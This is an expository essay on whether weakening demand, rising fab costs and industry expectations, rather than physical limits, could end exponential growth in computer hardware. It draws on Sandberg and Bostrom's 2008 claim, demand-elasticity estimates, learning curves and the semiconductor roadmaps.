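# Could Markets End the Exponential Growth of Computer Hardware? Demand, Investment and the Cost of Chip Factories

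## What grows exponentially in computing, and the claim that markets could end it

Computer hardware has improved exponentially since the 1960s, which means by a roughly constant percentage each year. Engineers achieved this mostly by making electronic components smaller. An investment loop funded the work. Each fall in the price of computing increased sales, and the money from those sales paid for the next, more expensive round of research and factories. Discussions of how the growth might end usually focus on physics, because components are approaching the size of atoms and heat is getting harder to remove. But the investment loop could weaken first, if customers no longer spend enough to justify the next round.

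### How chips are made

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, today often tens of billions, and the wiring between them. Engineers call the bare piece of silicon a die, a useful word because some products sold as one chip now contain two dies. Manufacturers build many dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across, then cut it up. If they can fit twice as many transistors on a wafer for less than twice the cost, each transistor gets cheaper. For decades this was the main reason computing got cheaper.

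Lithography prints the patterns. A machine projects light by way of a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The exposed pattern then determines where material stays and where it goes, and the process repeats for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer detail. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 millionths of a millimetre, and only one company makes them: ASML in the Netherlands, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware.) The mask also caps the size of a die. The machine steps the mask's image across the wafer, and no single die can outgrow that image, a limit that Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter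 GPUs?*

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips. Every few years the industry moves to a new generation of manufacturing technology, called a process generation. Each has a name such as "3-nanometre", which no longer matches the size of any physical feature. The newest generation in volume production is called the leading edge. Many well-known chip companies have no leading-edge fab. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, designs its chips and has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from one foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

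### Three quantities that grow at different speeds

People who say that hardware is growing exponentially may mean the number of transistors per chip, the computing power that a dollar buys, or the total computing power in use. These measures are now diverging, but they rose together for so long that people often overlook the difference.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors per chip doubles about every two years. The standard public series, in Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023), tracks the record count for each year from 1971 to 2021. Our World in Data recounts that Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, had only a handful of data points when he drew the first graph in 1965, and that he expected the trend to last at least ten more years. Growth since 2021 has to be judged from individual products. Rubin, the AI chip that Nvidia presented in early 2026,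 has 336 billion transistors, and its predecessor Blackwell has 208 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026*. Silicon Wire's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* gives 80 billion for the H100, released in 2022. From the H100 to Rubin, the count grew by a factor of 4.2 in four years, or a doubling every 1.9 years, which on its face is in line with Moore's law.

But the H100 was a single die. TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* describes Blackwell as two joined dies, each as large as the mask allows, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* says Rubin also has two. The number of transistors per die rose only from 80 billion in the H100 to 168 billion in Rubin, a doubling every 3.7 years.

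The manufacturing roadmap is slower still. TSMC (2025) announced that its A14 process, due in production in 2028, would fit a little over 20 per cent more logic circuitry into the same area than N2, which was due to enter volume production in late 2025. TSMC (2026) then announced A13, due in 2029, which shrinks the area by another 6 per cent. Together the two steps make logic about 28 per cent denser over four years. At that pace density would take about eleven years to double. TSMC also plans to raise the transistor count by producing, by 2028, packages that hold about ten large compute dies side by side. Ten dies have ten times the transistors of one but also use ten times the wafer area, so the buyer pays for most of that gain.

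Price-performance, the amount of computing one dollar buys, can improve even when transistor counts stall, because designers can make better use of the transistors they have. It can also improve while chips get more expensive. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost $5,700 and its H100 cost $34,000 at release, but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the most recent figure, a rise in AI chip performance per dollar of 49 per cent a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. This figure is uncertain because it covers only twelve quarters, to the end of 2025, and has a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Almost all of the improvement also came in one burst. Performance per dollar rose at only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then at close to a doubling each year as Blackwell took over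 sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues covered a longer period, with data on 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs (graphics processing units, chips first built for computer graphics that suit the arithmetic of AI) released from 2007 to 2025. They found that performance per dollar rose by 41 per cent a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31 per cent for the more precise 32-bit kind, though they left out about a third of the GPUs because they lacked a reliable price.

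Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such rates will continue. Much of the improvement came from measures that designers can't repeat indefinitely, such as computing with shorter, less precise numbers or putting two dies in one product. AI number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Installed computing power is the total capacity of all chips in use. The best current figures cover only AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every model into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that perhaps only 16 million were running, because installation takes months. Epoch AI finds that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. A more recent comparison in its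 *Data Insights* (November 2026) shows capacity growing by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

Growth that fast cannot come from better chips alone, and in 2024 it came mostly from higher spending. In constant 2025 dollars, the chip purchases that Epoch AI tracks rose from about $39 billion in 2023 to about $120 billion in 2024, while the average dollar bought 23 per cent more performance. Together, these increases meant that buyers acquired about 3.8 times as much new computing power as in 2023. Without any improvement in chips, they would still have acquired about three times as much. Nearly two-thirds of the 2024 money went on the H100 and the H200, which are built around the same die, so the typical new chip had no more transistors than the typical chip of 2023. In 2025, spending rose by 63 per cent and performance per dollar by 91 per cent. Installed computing power grew very quickly in both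 years, so its growth alone would not have shown that the main source had shifted from spending to performance per dollar.

### The claim of 2008

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) briefly states the idea that markets could end this growth. It examines what it would take to scan a human brain in detail and run a software model of it that behaves like the original. Its rough estimate of when this might become feasible depends heavily on how fast computers improve, so it includes an appendix on hardware trends.

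Their main estimate was that the computing power a dollar buys had increased tenfold every 5.6 years. That is 51 per cent a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's recent figure for AI chips, although the two figures cover different machines and use different measures. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted curves to twenty-year stretches of the data, the time for a tenfold gain ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 years. It was longest in the 1970s and 1980s, and they suggested this was because manufacturers were selling many cheap home computers with weaker processors. If they were right, the market had already slowed the growth of price-performance once, without any technical obstacle, before growth sped up again.

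Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over decades. For ordinary computers they used the formula

M = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/D)

where M is millions of arithmetic operations per second per dollar, t is the year and D is the number of years that a tenfold gain takes. One of the brain models they considered, with a hundred billion neurons of 10,000 compartments each, needs 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. To buy that for a million dollars, M has to reach 1.2 million, and solving for the year gives t ≈ 2007 + 6.5D. With D at 3.5 years the machine arrives around 2030. With D at 5.6 it arrives around 2043, and with D at 8.7 in the early 2060s. All of these dates assume that the exponential growth of price-performance goes on long enough, which is why it mattered to ask what could stop it.

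Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that the exponential trends would presumably break at some point. Heat looked like a serious problem for large parallel machines beyond the following ten or twenty years. But they were unconvinced by arguments that the limits of current technology are permanent. Computing had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits while the trend stayed fairly stable, and companies with large vested interests in further growth would spend heavily to close technical gaps. They thought growth was more likely to end because "the feedback producing exponential growth is weakened by changes in the marketplace".

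They then listed five such changes, each of which would affect the investment loop at a different point:

- Lowered demand: cheaper computing no longer brings in enough extra sales, so revenue stops growing.
- Lowered expectations: companies have to commit money years before the sales arrive, and if they expect less they invest less, whatever customers would in fact have bought.
- Rising production facility costs: the same revenue pays for fewer steps forward. Rock's law, the claim that the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles about every four years, describes this pressure.
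- Long development times: money spent today takes longer to come back as better products, and the loop turns more slowly.
- More efficient software: users get more work out of the machines they own and have less reason to replace them. Sandberg and Bostrom put a "perhaps" in front of this one, yet it is the only one they explained, in a footnote about wasteful programs that push people to upgrade.

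They wrote little more on the matter. They gave no figures for any of the five, didn't rank them, and set no date. They claimed only that a weaker market is more likely to end the growth than an insurmountable technical barrier, so one could accept the claim and still expect the growth to go on for a long time. The surrounding text is about operations per second per dollar, which makes price-performance the fairest test of the claim. Neither a stall in transistors per chip nor a surge in installed computing power would settle whether they were right.

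They also gave reasons to expect growth to continue. If miniaturisation became difficult, manufacturers could still raise performance by having many processors work in parallel. The fastest supercomputers of the time already did this, and their performance had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years, much faster than that of single-processor machines. High sales volumes would also lower prices even if processors got no faster. Only about 15 per cent of humanity owned a computer in 2008, and as others grew richer, their purchases would pay for further development.

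Their last point was that one group of users can benefit from demand created by another. Scientists had begun to run calculations on GPUs whose development gamers had paid for. This point has held up well. By June 2025 all five of the world's fastest supercomputers used GPUs, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. Sandberg and Bostrom also saw that the main customers might come to want something else, though they had battery-saving consumer devices in mind. Instead, AI became the main customer, and it has little use for the 64-bit precision on which much scientific computing relies. Among Nvidia's best datacentre GPUs, 64-bit performance peaked in 2022 and has since declined, while 16-bit performance has kept climbing.

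### An end, a slowdown or a fall

Sandberg and Bostrom expected parallelism and high sales volumes to yield "a slower exponential growth" in computing per dollar if miniaturisation failed. Over a short period, slower exponential growth can be very hard to distinguish from an end to exponential growth. Suppose a dollar buys 100 units of computing today. If that amount grows by 49 per cent a year, a dollar buys about 5,400 units in ten years. If the rate drops to 20 per cent, it buys about 620. If growth becomes linear, adding 49 units each year, it buys 590. The 20 per cent and linear cases then differ by only 5 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in any of the measurements above. After twenty years, a dollar buys about 3,800 units at 20 per cent growth and 1,080 with linear growth.

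Epoch AI's sales data suggest that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than before. It grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. The data also hint at a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find it statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull before Rubin chips appeared in Nvidia's accounts.

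A fall in output is more severe, because the industry sells less computing power than it did the year before. It need not do lasting damage to price-performance, since a chip maker can have a terrible year and still release a better product the next. It also need not shrink installed computing power. Chips stay in service for several years, so even if sales halved, the total would keep rising as long as new chips added more capacity than retired ones removed.

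## How falling prices and rising demand pay for the next generation of chips

Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* that Moore's law "is really about economics". When he drew his first graph, the military was the main buyer of integrated circuits (chips that carry many components). These chips cost more than the same circuits made from separate parts, and Moore wanted to persuade readers that they would become the cheaper option.

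The investment loop started with a pricing decision. In *Keynote Address*, a talk from the late 1990s, Moore credited it to Robert Noyce, his Intel co-founder. Noyce proposed that chip makers sell integrated circuits for less than customers would spend on assembling the circuits themselves. This led to high-volume manufacturing, and costs began a long decline. By the time of the talk, a transistor in a memory chip cost about 120 billionths of a dollar and the industry earned $150 billion a year.

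### What each step of the loop takes for granted

The loop's first step, from a better process to cheaper transistors, depends on keeping processing costs under control. Flamm (2004) set out the arithmetic in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*. Each process generation typically made features 30 per cent smaller in each direction, which halved the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). If a square centimetre of good silicon costs the same to process as before, the component also costs half as much. With a new generation every three years, its cost falls by 21 per cent a year.

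Prices in fact fell faster. After adjusting for quality, Flamm found that memory chips and microprocessors got about 30 per cent cheaper each year from 1974 to 1995. For memory, the difference arose because designers packed components more tightly than finer lithography alone allowed. The assumption of steady processing costs held up fairly well, because a growing share of the chips on each wafer worked. The loop also depends on manufacturers passing their savings on to buyers. Competition usually forces them to, but prices can diverge from costs for years. In the late 1990s prices fell by more than 60 per cent a year, faster than technology could explain, and Flamm attributed much of the excess to temporary causes such as fiercer competition and swings in demand.

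People then have to find new uses for the cheaper chips, and nobody can list these uses in advance. Moore recalled a panel of industry executives in 1964. One predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) a year. Another expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, which Moore thought ridiculous, since his own team was struggling to make a handful. A third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, the forecasts implied that the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total manufacturing cost of $30,000. The forecasts of gates per wafer and cost per wafer turned out to be about right, once Moore had allowed for inflation and larger wafers. The demand forecast, which he had considered the most perceptive of the three, was far too low.

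Selling more transistors doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue. Silicon sells at a steady price per unit area. Moore said it had been around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, and Rhines (2019), in *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law*, found revenue per unit area roughly constant over twenty-five years of data. If a new process doubles the number of transistors in a given area and the price of that area stays the same, the price of a transistor halves. If customers then buy exactly twice as many transistors, the industry sells the same area of silicon and earns the same revenue. Revenue grows only if they buy more than twice as many.

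For the cycle to continue, companies must also reinvest the revenue in research and capital expenditure, though their owners could take it as profit. Competition is again the main reason they reinvest. A company that stays on an old process gets fewer transistors out of the same expensive silicon, so its products cost more and perform worse, which Moore called "competitively catastrophic". Each dollar reinvested must also produce about as much progress as it did in the previous generation. If the next process generation costs twice as much to develop and equip, revenue has to double for progress to continue at the same rate.

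### How strongly demand has to respond

Economists measure the response of buyers by the price elasticity of demand, η, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Let P be the price of a unit of computing and Q the number of units that people buy in a year. For small changes,

η = −(dQ/Q) / (dP/P)

If η is the same at every price, integrating this gives Q = A × P^(−η), where A stands for everything else that affects demand. Revenue R is price times quantity, so

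R = P × Q = A × P^(1 − η)

When η is above 1, the exponent is negative and revenue rises as the price falls. When η is below 1, a lower price leads customers to buy more units but spend less in total. Halving the price multiplies revenue by 2^(η − 1), which is 1.41 for an η of 1.5 and 0.81 for an η of 0.7.

If fabs keep getting more expensive, an η just above 1 is not enough for revenue to keep pace. Suppose the price of a unit of computing halves every two years, close to the 30 per cent a year that Flamm measured, and the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles every four years, following Rock's law. In four years the price falls to a quarter, so revenue changes by a factor of 4^(η − 1). Revenue must at least double in that time to match fab costs, so η must be at least 1.5. The last column of the table shows how many fabs an industry's annual revenue could buy after twenty years if it could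 buy a hundred at the start.

| η | Units sold after the price halves | Revenue after the price halves | Fabs that a year's revenue buys after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 0.81 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | 3 |
| 1.3 | × 2.46 | × 1.23 | 25 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | 100 |

More generally, if the price halves every h years and the cost of a fab doubles every d years, the break-even point is

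η = 1 + h/d

The break-even η depends a good deal on how fast fab costs rise and how fast the price of computing falls. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay on the future of computers, gives a doubling time of three years for the price of a fab, which would raise the break-even η to 1.67. If fab costs still double every four years but the price of computing takes four years to halve, η has to be 2. Slower improvement in price-performance therefore makes the next generation of chips harder to pay for, unless fab costs also grow more slowly.

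The loop can continue for a time after it falls short of break-even, because an industry with plenty of revenue can build fewer fabs or spend a larger share of its income on them. Moore wrote in 2006 that capital costs were rising faster than revenue, and chips have kept improving in the twenty years since.

### Richer buyers and new uses

The break-even calculation holds A constant, so demand changes only with price. But demand also rises as people get richer and spend part of the extra income on computing. To double in four years, revenue has to grow by 19 per cent a year. If incomes grow by 3 per cent a year, and each extra 1 per cent of income raises demand for computing by 1.5 per cent, income growth adds about 4.5 per cent a year to revenue whatever happens to prices. This lowers the break-even η from 1.5 to 1.37. If new uses add another 10 per cent a year, the break-even η falls to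 1.10.

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained why some technologies keep attracting new uses. What they called general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, spread to many industries, keep improving, and make it easier for the industries that use them to innovate. A faster processor makes new kinds of software worth writing, and the new software makes a still faster processor worth designing. Chipmakers and software developers don't collect the full benefit they create for each other, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both to invest too little.

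If they are right, the loop itself causes part of the growth in A. That growth is also slow to arrive, because someone has to think of the new use, build it and persuade others to adopt it. In *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT*, Bayoumi and Haacker (2002) similarly distinguish between the early gains from a general purpose technology, which come from lower prices and new products, and the later gains, which come from businesses reorganising their work around it.

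AI is a clear case of a new use. Spending on AI chips tripled in 2024, while Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose 23 per cent. For that gain alone to explain the extra spending, η would have to be above 6, far higher than any of the estimates below. Most of the growth must have come from buyers who wanted more computing at any given price.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Chipmaking's share of the American economy gives a first idea of how well the loop worked. According to Flamm's figures, it rose from 0.04 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1958 to 0.77 per cent in 1997. From 1975 to 1995 it rose from 0.13 to 0.70 per cent, a factor of 5.4. Prices falling by 30 per cent a year would have dropped by a factor of about 1,250 over those twenty years. If chip spending would otherwise have grown in line with GDP, and falling prices explain the entire rise in its share, then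 the price elasticity of demand, η, satisfies 1,250^(η − 1) = 5.4 and is about 1.24.

This figure is crude. It is too high because it attributes to falling prices any demand that came from new uses. But it also understates world demand, because it is based on American production at a time when the United States was losing ground to other producers. Either way, it is well below 1.5, yet revenue came close to keeping up with Rock's law. American GDP in current dollars grew by nearly 8 per cent a year in those two decades, and chipmaking's share of it rose, so the value of chip production doubled about every 4.3 years.

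Bayoumi and Haacker estimated η directly, with data on 41 countries from 1992 to 1999. They related each country's purchases of computer hardware to its price and to income per person, allowing for fixed differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year. Their η was 1.3 for hardware and 0.9 for telecommunications equipment. Demand rose by 1.2 to 1.8 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. The estimate of η for hardware fell to 1.1 when they used only 18 countries, mostly those with the largest markets and the best data. It rose to between 1.5 and 1.8 when they used national accounts for the United States and France alone and did not allow for year-by-year changes.

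The 41-country estimate of 1.3 largely reflects how buyers reacted when computers became cheaper or more expensive in their own currency, and they may react differently to decades of cheaper computing. Each country's price series is the American one converted at the exchange rate, and the allowance for each year removes whatever all countries share, including the worldwide fall in computer prices. The remaining variation comes mostly from differences in exchange rates and inflation.

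Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, proposed treating the long fall in computer prices as a natural experiment, in which the quantities firms buy as prices fall trace out the demand curve. This works only if the curve doesn't shift. It was shifting in the years when programmers were inventing spreadsheets and desktop publishing, so a simple comparison of prices with purchases would attribute to low prices the purchases that those inventions caused.

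Recent estimates for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers by the hour, are lower. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a study of cryptocurrency mining, collects several of them. For Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, η was estimated at 1.2. Newer studies put it between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, and at about 0.5 in a comparison of standard and spare capacity. If the newer estimates applied to the whole market over the long run, lower prices would now be shrinking revenue.

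Short-run estimates of demand elasticity probably miss most of the new uses that lower prices eventually make possible, because a firm that rents servers can adjust its use within weeks but can't invent a new line of business that quickly. Switching between types of machine biases the estimates in the opposite direction. When one type gets cheaper, some customers move to it from another, which raises its measured elasticity without adding much to total demand. The same problem affects *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry*, which covers individual models of personal computer sold in the United States from 1977 to 1988.

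An elasticity for computers is also not the same as one for chips. If chips make up half the price of a machine, halving the price of chips makes the machine only a quarter cheaper, and buyers respond to that smaller cut. But computer makers can also use cheaper chips to put more memory and processing into each machine. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

How much new uses must add to demand depends on η, which is very uncertain. Under the earlier assumptions about prices, fab costs and incomes, if η is 1.3, new uses need to add only about 2.5 per cent a year to demand for revenue to keep up with the cost of fabs, which seems easy for a general purpose technology. If η is 0.7, they need to add 26 per cent a year, which would take something like the AI boom every year.

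### Learning by doing as a rival explanation

Another explanation for falling prices leaves revenue out. Manufacturers get better with practice, so their costs depend on how many units they have ever made. A learning curve has the form

C = C₁ × X^(−b)

where C is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative output and C₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of X cuts the cost by the same percentage. With b at 0.32, for example, the cut is 20 per cent.

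Rhines plots revenue per transistor since 1954 against the cumulative number of transistors and gets a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. He uses revenue because companies keep their costs secret. He considers the curve more basic than Moore's law and expects it to hold for as long as anyone makes transistors or similar switches.

A given type of chip becomes cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience with it. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, write that up to 90 per cent of a new chip's early output can be faulty. With experience the failure rate can drop below 10 per cent, and since a faulty chip costs as much to process as a good one, the cost of each working chip falls to about a ninth of its initial level. Using quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992, they found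 that costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated a fall of about 22 per cent per doubling for foundries between 2004 and 2019.

It is less clear that practice explains progress from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one memory generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases, and then only slightly. Goldberg and colleagues, however, found that experience with one technology lowered a foundry's costs in others. If Irwin and Klenow's result is more typical, manufacturers start each generation near the top of a new learning curve, and the long smooth line since 1954 is due more to the new processes they paid for than to practice.

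Under the learning account, costs fall much more slowly if sales stop growing. Suppose cumulative output has been doubling every year, and each doubling cuts the cost of a transistor by 30 per cent. If annual sales then level off, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that four, and the next eight. After ten years of level sales, a transistor still costs about 40 per cent of what it did at the start. If costs instead fell by 30 per cent a year regardless of sales, it would cost less than 3 per cent.

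The data barely distinguish these two possibilities, because sales have never stalled for long enough. As long as cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage per doubling also falls by a fixed percentage per year, so both descriptions fit equally well. Lower prices could even be causing the higher output. For years economists quoted a learning rate of 28 per cent for chips. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure to a simple comparison of average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, and doubted that such a raw correlation meant much.

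Rhines notes that memory prices rose above the learning curve from 2016 to 2018 because demand had outrun supply, so this short disruption is weak evidence about costs. He also shows that memory makers have produced far more transistors than other chip makers and sell them for much less. That fits the learning account, although memory is also a simpler and more repetitive product, which could partly explain the lower prices.

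In practice, learning and investment overlap. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields, the share of chips that function, and not from volume alone. Companies have to pay engineers to do that work. The two accounts still have different implications when η is between 0 and 1. At 0.7, halving the price raises unit sales by 62 per cent but cuts revenue by 19 per cent. Costs would keep falling if progress depends on learning from volume, but the next generation of chips would be harder to fund if it depends on revenue.

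### The loop in reverse

A simple model shows how that trouble would develop. Suppose the industry sets aside a fixed share of its revenue and starts a new process generation whenever it has saved enough. Each generation halves the price of computing and costs 1.41 times as much as the one before, so costs double over two generations. At first, saving for a new generation takes two years.

With η at 1.5, revenue also grows by a factor of 1.41 with each generation, and a new generation arrives every two years indefinitely. With η at 1.3, revenue grows more slowly than costs, and the wait lengthens by 15 per cent each time, to 2.3 years, then 2.6, then 3. After five generations the wait is four years, and annual growth in price-performance has fallen from 41 per cent to 19 per cent. With η at 0.7, the wait grows to 3.5 years, then 6.1, then 10.6.

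The elasticity can fall as a product matures. In *Measuring the Role of Technology-Push and Demand-Pull*, Kim and Lee (2009) model the memory market on the assumption that buyers value each improvement less than the last. As buyers come to care more about price than quality, manufacturers have less reason to develop better chips and more reason to cut the price of existing ones.

Rising incomes and new uses can stop the wait between chip generations from lengthening forever, because a longer wait gives them more time to raise revenue. If together they raise revenue by 7 per cent a year, the wait settles at about two years when η is 1.3 and about eight years when η is 0.7. With an eight-year wait, price-performance still grows exponentially, but by only 9 per cent a year.

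However, new uses depend partly on better chips. When new machines are hardly faster than old ones, programmers have less reason to write software that needs them, and customers put off replacing their old ones. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth have modelled this cycle for general-purpose processors. If new uses stopped appearing and the 7 per cent a year fell to 3, the eight-year interval would grow to almost nineteen.

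## Vested interests, industry plans and expectations

In the model at the end of the last section, the industry starts a new process generation as soon as it has saved enough money. Real chip companies can't decide this alone, because a new generation needs machines, chemicals and design software from many firms. Most of these firms have to commit money years before the first chip goes on sale. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the vested interests of large companies favour more of this spending, and lowered expectations would discourage it.

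A vested interest is a stake that leads a company to spend money on keeping growth going. ASML, for example, sells lithography machines to chipmakers that want to print finer detail, and it would lose much of its business if they no longer wanted finer detail. A self-fulfilling expectation is a forecast that comes true because everyone plans by it. If a phone maker believes a better manufacturing process will be available in 2028, it designs a phone for that process, and its orders help pay for the chip factory.

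Vested interests and self-fulfilling expectations both lead companies to invest, but the first depend on what a company stands to gain or lose, and the second on what it thinks others will do. The phone maker may not care whether transistors keep shrinking, and would happily stay with the old process if it thought its rivals would too. A company with a large enough stake might keep investing even after others had lost confidence.

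### Why companies have to move together

Suppose a toolmaker is deciding whether to spend $100 million now on a machine for the next process generation. It will get $150 million back if a materials supplier, a design-software company, a chipmaker and a chip designer all have their parts ready on time, and nothing if any of them is late.

The toolmaker thinks each of the four is 90 per cent likely to be ready. The chance that all four are ready is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the investment would return $98 million on average and isn't worth making. If the toolmaker were 97 per cent sure of each, the chance would be 89 per cent and the average return $133 million.

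The other four companies face similar calculations. If they notice the toolmaker hesitating, they become less confident too, which gives the toolmaker more reason to hesitate. So the same five companies, with the same technology and customers, could all invest or all hold back. To get them to invest, someone has to convince each company that the others will be ready on the same date.

### The roadmaps

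American chipmakers began to plan together in the late 1980s, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. They set up a research consortium called SEMATECH with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department, according to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the planning workshops that followed. In 1991 nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government considered whether the industry could advance its technology about one generation ahead of schedule by 2000. People in the industry generally thought it could, but companies doubted that the acceleration would be profitable.

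The first full national roadmap came out of a workshop that Gordon Moore chaired in 1992. About 200 participants, in eleven working groups, set out what each part of the manufacturing process would need over the next fifteen years. They expected features to shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 thousandths of a millimetre by 2007. They also made steady processing costs, on which the investment loop depends, a shared target. They wanted the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon to fall from $4.00 to $3.50 over the same period, and divided this cost among the manufacturing steps, with 35 per cent for lithography, for example. A toolmaker could therefore see what its machine would have to do, when customers would need it and roughly how much they could pay.

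The next edition, in 1994, assumed that the number of components on a chip would continue to quadruple every three years. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel write that the participants kept Moore's law as their assumption because they could not agree on how progress would slow. Everyone already knew the old trend and could plan by it without negotiating a new rate.

SEMATECH also aimed to shorten the interval between process generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still showed three-year intervals, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year pace. Industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined their American counterpart to produce an international roadmap.

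Some in the industry repeatedly called for a slower pace because research and new equipment were so expensive. Flamm explains that nobody slowed down because any company that did risked letting its rivals reach the market first with better chips. The roadmap helped suppliers be ready at the same time, but it didn't stop companies from trying to get ahead of its schedule.

Vested interests also shaped the expectations. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore promoted his law partly because doing so served his own companies. Intel could keep up the pace only if other firms developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his closest associates publicised the trend and helped establish the roadmaps. In Lécuyer's account, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

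### How much can belief explain?

In 1996, Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes this remark and a similar one by Carver Mead, a computer scientist who made early calculations of how far transistors could shrink. Mead said that Moore's observation gave people permission to believe that progress would continue, and that some of them then worked out that it could, which encouraged others.

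Schaller extended the idea to the cycle between software and hardware. Programmers wrote larger programs because they expected more memory and faster processors. Microsoft Word grew from 27,000 lines of code in its first version to about 2 million by the mid-1990s. However, Schaller thought the influence of users' expectations was far from proven or disproved and that studying it would take surveys and more interviews.

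Self-fulfilling expectations can't fully explain the growth of computer hardware, because they don't explain why other industries didn't improve as fast. Moore used to joke that if aircraft had improved as quickly as chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel. Airlines would have wanted such a plane, but no shared plan could have produced it. Chips are unusual because they consist of huge numbers of similar parts that manufacturers can shrink together. The growth also required computers that could use the extra transistors and people who wanted to buy those computers.

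Schaller's own history is compatible with this objection. It traces Moore's law to the planar process of 1959, which let manufacturers build and connect many components on a flat surface, and it heavily emphasizes later improvements in manufacturing. Expectations could help companies agree on when to take the next step, but only if that step was technically possible.

Pessimistic forecasts didn't stop chipmakers from shrinking transistors, which suggests that belief alone did not sustain the industry's progress. In 1995 Dan Hutcheson, the president of the market research company VLSI Research, predicted that the price of a transistor would reach its minimum between 2003 and 2005, after which there would be no economic reason to make transistors smaller. Schaller lists several similar predictions. A company that agreed with Hutcheson still had to keep up with competitors that didn't, so a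 pessimistic forecast could slow the industry only if nearly everyone acted on it at once.

### Paying a supplier to solve the problem

ASML (2012) announced that three of its customers, the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung, would contribute €1.38 billion over five years to its research on new lithography machines, notably those using EUV light. They would also buy 23 per cent of the company for €3.85 billion. ASML planned to return all the share money to its other shareholders, so only the research contributions would directly pay for better machines. The new shares carried no votes except in exceptional circumstances, which limited the three companies' control over a supplier they all needed.

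Semiconductor Digest reported that Intel promised €829 million, or 60 per cent of the research money, even though the results would be available to every chipmaker. Competitors could therefore benefit without paying. Intel presumably thought the machines were worth the cost anyway, and as an ASML shareholder it would profit when competitors bought them. TSMC and Samsung promised €276 million each.

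Samsung and TSMC were using EUV lithography in volume production by 2019. Intel, which had paid for most of the research, followed only in 2023. For the industry as a whole, this is a good example of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected from companies with vested interests.

The same programme's second aim, which failed, was for ASML to develop tools for wafers 45 centimetres across, to replace the usual 30-centimetre ones. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so manufacturers hoped to make each chip more cheaply. Chipmakers had wanted pilot lines by 2016 and high-volume fabs by 2018, according to *What Happened To 450mm?* by LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire.

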